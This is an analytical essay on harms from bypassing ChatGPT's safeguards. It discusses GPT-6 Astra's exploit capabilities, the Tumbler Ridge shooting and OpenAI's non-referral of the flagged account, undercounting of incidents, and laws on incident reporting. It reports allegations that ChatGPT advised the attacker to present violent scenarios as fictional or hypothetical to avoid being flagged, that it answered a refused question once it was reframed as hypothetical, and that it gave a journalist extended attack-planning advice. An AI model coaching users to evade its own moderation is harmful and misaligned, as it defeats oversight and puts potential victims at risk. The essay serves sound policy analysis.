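A bypass that works is therefore probably more dangerous on a 2026 model than on a 2023 one, at least in biology. It is less certain that total risk has grown, because far fewer attempts should now succeed. The Active Site trial leaves a wide range of possible uplift from 2025 models, and nobody has a good count of serious attempts, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that total risk has risen or fallen since 2023.

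### Why hacking is different

The need for hands-on skill and scarce materials, the best reason to expect low uplift in biology, hardly applies in cybersecurity. An attacker can run a program seconds after the model writes it, read the error message if it fails, and ask for a correction. A beginner growing cells may wait days to learn that something went wrong, and may never find out what. Software is also free to copy, so an attacker can repeat one success against thousands of victims.

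Models have also become visibly better at attacking software. The criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested in 2023 produced no exploit that worked on a real target. Three years later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on them, the model found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI ran the V8 test with access that ordinary users don't have.

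OpenAI first said only that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra. It then confirmed the rating, delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, so a large number of people can now try to bypass its safeguards.

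Defenders can act quickly too. OpenAI said it was reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers, and an attack that relies on them should stop working on any computer with the fix installed. A vaccine against a new pathogen would take much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix.

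## How much harm does the public record miss or overstate?

The total risk from bypasses depends partly on how many people seriously try to do harm with ChatGPT and how many succeed. Published cases are a poor guide to both numbers, because a harmful use becomes public only after four steps. Someone has to detect it, link it to a particular model, recover the conversation and disclose it. If $N$ is the true number of cases, the expected number on the public record is

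$$R = N \times d \times m \times c \times p$$

where $d$ is the chance of detection, and $m$, $c$ and $p$ are the chances of the next three steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

With the invented chances below, the same ten public cases fit three very different totals:

| | Mostly visible | Partly visible | Mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the case | 80% | 50% | 20% |
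| Links it to the model | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Recovers the conversation | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Discloses it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of becoming public | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| True cases behind ten public ones | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

None of these chances is absurd, but the totals they give differ a hundredfold. False entries in the public record usually change the totals less. If four of the ten public cases turn out not to be real, each total falls by 40%. But if all ten are false, the record is no evidence of hidden cases either. That is a serious possibility for bypasses, since so few public cases come close to passing the five-part test.

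### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to DW, she then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. About a dozen people took part in the debate, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account but told the police about it only after the attack. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government says that OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting planned beforehand, and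 did not mention the account.

By June 2025 OpenAI had completed the first three steps: it had detected the activity, knew which model was involved, and had the conversation. It told no one outside the company until eight people had been killed. If the attacker had changed her mind, the public would probably never have heard of the account. In its April 2026 policy statement, OpenAI says that most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, "happen directly between OpenAI and the user".

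OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary said OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police under its revised criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. The letter says work on the criteria began "several months ago" but doesn't say when they changed. If the new criteria were in place before February, rechecking old bans against them might have alerted police to the account in time.

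One reason OpenAI doesn't refer every alarming account to the police is that a police visit can be distressing. Most people who write about violence never commit any, so a low threshold would send officers to many harmless users. But the company could still publish how many accounts it bans for violence without reporting those users to the police.

For seven months, the Tumbler Ridge case looked like a missed warning in which the attacker had not bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards. Then, in September, a Mother Jones article described some of her chats. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the article says ChatGPT advised her to avoid being flagged by presenting violent scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. It also says ChatGPT declined to answer a question about attacking a college campus, then answered when she called it hypothetical.

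If this is accurate, she disguised her request, while most of the other known individual attackers seem to have asked plain questions. The chatbot itself allegedly suggested the disguise, as in the Raine family's account. However, the article doesn't describe its sources, and its author was still trying to get answers from the company, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). In November, a media report also alleged that the chatbot advised her on assembling and using accessories for weapons, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026).

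Even with these allegations, the case does not pass the five-part test, because nobody has shown publicly that she used any of the answers or that the attack would have been less deadly without them. But the public account of a case can change a lot after most people have stopped reading about it, as this one did. Other attacks that seem to involve only plain questions could look different once the full chats are public.

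### Why cases go missing

Known offenders are disproportionately careless or unlucky. One of the Kaikatsu suspects reported the attack live on social media, and some romance scammers told ChatGPT that scamming was their job. Someone who bypassed a safeguard and stole money without being detected would not appear in any of the sources. How this skews estimates of ChatGPT's contribution is hard to say, because skilled criminals are probably better at avoiding arrest but also need less help.

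Even when police catch someone, they may not look at the chats. A fraud investigator with bank records and a confession has little reason to find out who wrote the messages, let alone whether a chatbot first refused to write them. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) reports a *Washington Post* review that found ChatGPT logs cited in 12 US cases. That is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, probably as much because anyone rarely checks the logs as because people rarely misuse ChatGPT. The figure also doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because a log can be evidence of what a suspect was thinking even if ChatGPT gave no help.

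Because the Tumbler Ridge attacker is dead, there will be no criminal trial where her chats might have become public. Canada's federal police, the RCMP, said in September that every company that had received a request for information had complied, so investigators may well have more information than the public does. The lawsuits could eventually make some of it public.

Each company also sees only its own platform, so when one chatbot refused a question and the Boko Haram units tried another, neither company would have had a record of the whole attempt.

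Companies largely decide what to disclose. OpenAI selects the cases in its threat reports and did not tell the authorities about the accounts it suspended over weapons questions. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government needed to know what conversations "law enforcement is currently blind to", according to 620 CKRM.

### Why some recorded cases shouldn't count

Other reports make the harm look worse than it is. In April 2026 a journalist for Mother Jones (2026) opened a free ChatGPT account and simulated planning a mass shooting. The chatbot resisted at first, then gave him extensive advice on weapons and tactics for about 20 minutes before it stopped. This is worrying evidence about the safeguards, particularly two months after Tumbler Ridge, but nobody was hurt.

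Incident databases do not always make that distinction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could cause it. One entry, *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability*, covers researchers who jailbroke ChatGPT and other chatbots. The monitor classifies it as an incident on the grounds that the production of dangerous knowledge is "a realized harm, not just a potential one". By that standard, almost any safety test that gets dangerous information out of a chatbot is an incident. The five-part test would exclude this entry because nobody used the answers to hurt anyone.

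A second entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, covers the users who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. It lists death and injury among the types of harm, but its explanation says only that users could "potentially" carry out harmful acts. AI generated the explanations in both entries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views.

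The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists the AI system in the Kaikatsu breach as unknown, even though the harm was real. Someone who searched both databases for harm by ChatGPT could find the two entries without a known victim and miss the theft of more than seven million customer records. The databases are useful for finding cases, but counting their entries doesn't measure harm.

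Counting lawsuits can also overstate the number of incidents, because at least 37 concern one attack in Tumbler Ridge. Victims' families filed seven in April, and survivors later filed 30 more, according to a press report reposted by the law firm Edelson.

Journalists and police also use "ChatGPT" loosely. Ryuki Hayashi's "unofficial version of ChatGPT" may not have run on an OpenAI model, and headlines about the Mexican breach gave ChatGPT and Claude equal prominence, though Claude ran most of the commands. Early police claims can also be too large. In the Rakuten case, the arrests covered only a small fraction of the phone lines that police suspected the boys of obtaining. News stories often repeat the larger figure, and few readers see a correction if a court later accepts a smaller one.

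The most common exaggeration is probably to describe an attacker's questions as planning. Tangermann, in *Even After Two Massacres, OpenAI Still Hasn’t Stopped ChatGPT*, says the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge attackers both used chatbots to "extensively plan their crimes". His examples from Florida are questions about how the country would react to a shooting, which ammunition to use and how to turn off a gun's safety switch. The last two answers could have had practical value, though a gun's manual also explains the safety switch. "Extensively plan" suggests that ChatGPT helped design the attack, which is a much stronger claim than that it answered these questions. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the September allegations make his wording more plausible, although they describe a scenario with a different target.

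### What companies have to report

As of July 2026, no US federal law required AI companies to report users' questions about making weapons or threatening public safety, according to CybersecAsia. The main federal proposal on incidents is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which a single Republican sponsor introduced in June. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with no amendments listed (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

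The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers of designated models seven days to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce. Most of these events concern what a model does or can do, such as resisting human control, finding software flaws on a dangerous scale or helping people make weapons. The bill's reference to attempts to "circumvent safeguards" means attempts by the model, not by a user.

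Misuse by users could still qualify if it revealed that a model gives people dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The bill also covers near misses, including ones where a disaster was likely and only the user's lack of ability or intent prevented it. OpenAI might therefore have had to report some of the conversations about biological weapons. It would not have had to report a romance scam, a fake nude or a suicidal teenager's disguised request. The Tumbler Ridge account probably wouldn't have qualified either, unless the Secretary had added a category for cases like it.

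The reports would also add little to the public record. The bill exempts them from freedom-of-information requests and bars their use as evidence in court cases against the developer, so outsiders would still have to rely on leaks, lawsuits and what companies choose to publish. There is a good argument for these protections, since companies will report more candidly if a report can't be used against them. A Senate bill introduced in July, listed in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), is also meant to improve the tracking of AI incidents.

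Two current laws require AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", a narrow category centered on catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system indirectly led to. That wording could cover a user's misuse, but the reports go to regulators, not the public, and a company would find it as hard as anyone else to prove that its system led to the harm.

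Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, applies more directly to cases like Tumbler Ridge. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. A new regulator would write guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, which is weaker than imposing a duty to do so. The bill also doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, objected that it doesn't require them to report violent content to police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

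Canada's Bill C-34 requires social media companies to publish safety plans that include the number of times they notified the police. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes this as publishing policies and statistics instead of having a duty to report each incident. Similar figures from chatbot companies would improve the public record, because a yearly count would include cases in which nobody was hurt and that no journalist covered. But the figures would not show how many of the users reported to police had bypassed a safeguard.

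None of this will happen soon. A House of Commons committee was still considering the bill in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government expects to take 18 months to set up the regulator after the bill passes, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

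The lack of proven cases is very weak evidence that small harms are rare. If each real case had a 1% chance of becoming public, there could be 300 cases and still a 5% chance that none had surfaced. If the chance were 0.1%, the same would be true of 3,000 cases. The lower figure may be closer for fraud, because a person who loses $900 to a scammer will rarely learn that a chatbot wrote the messages. Court cases and news stories can't settle how common these harms are. Independent researchers could get a better estimate by examining a random sample of flagged conversations, or police could routinely check the devices of people arrested for fraud.

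A catastrophe would be much harder to miss. If an attack killed thousands of people, investigators would search every device and demand records from every AI company. Suppose ChatGPT's role in each such attack had an 80% chance of coming out. The chance that it stayed hidden in two attacks would then be 4%. So jailbroken ChatGPT has probably not caused a catastrophe so far.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence about the future than about the past. ChatGPT has been public for about four years. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of having seen none by now. Even if catastrophes happened every 16 months on average, there would be a 5% chance of having seen none. A 1% annual chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people amounts to an expected 10,000 deaths a year, far more than all the deaths in the known cases.

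The relevant period is also shorter than four years, because OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025. It considered the models from most of the uneventful years less dangerous. Near misses are more informative than catastrophes because there are more of them, but the public mainly hears about them when the police make an arrest or an employee talks to a journalist.
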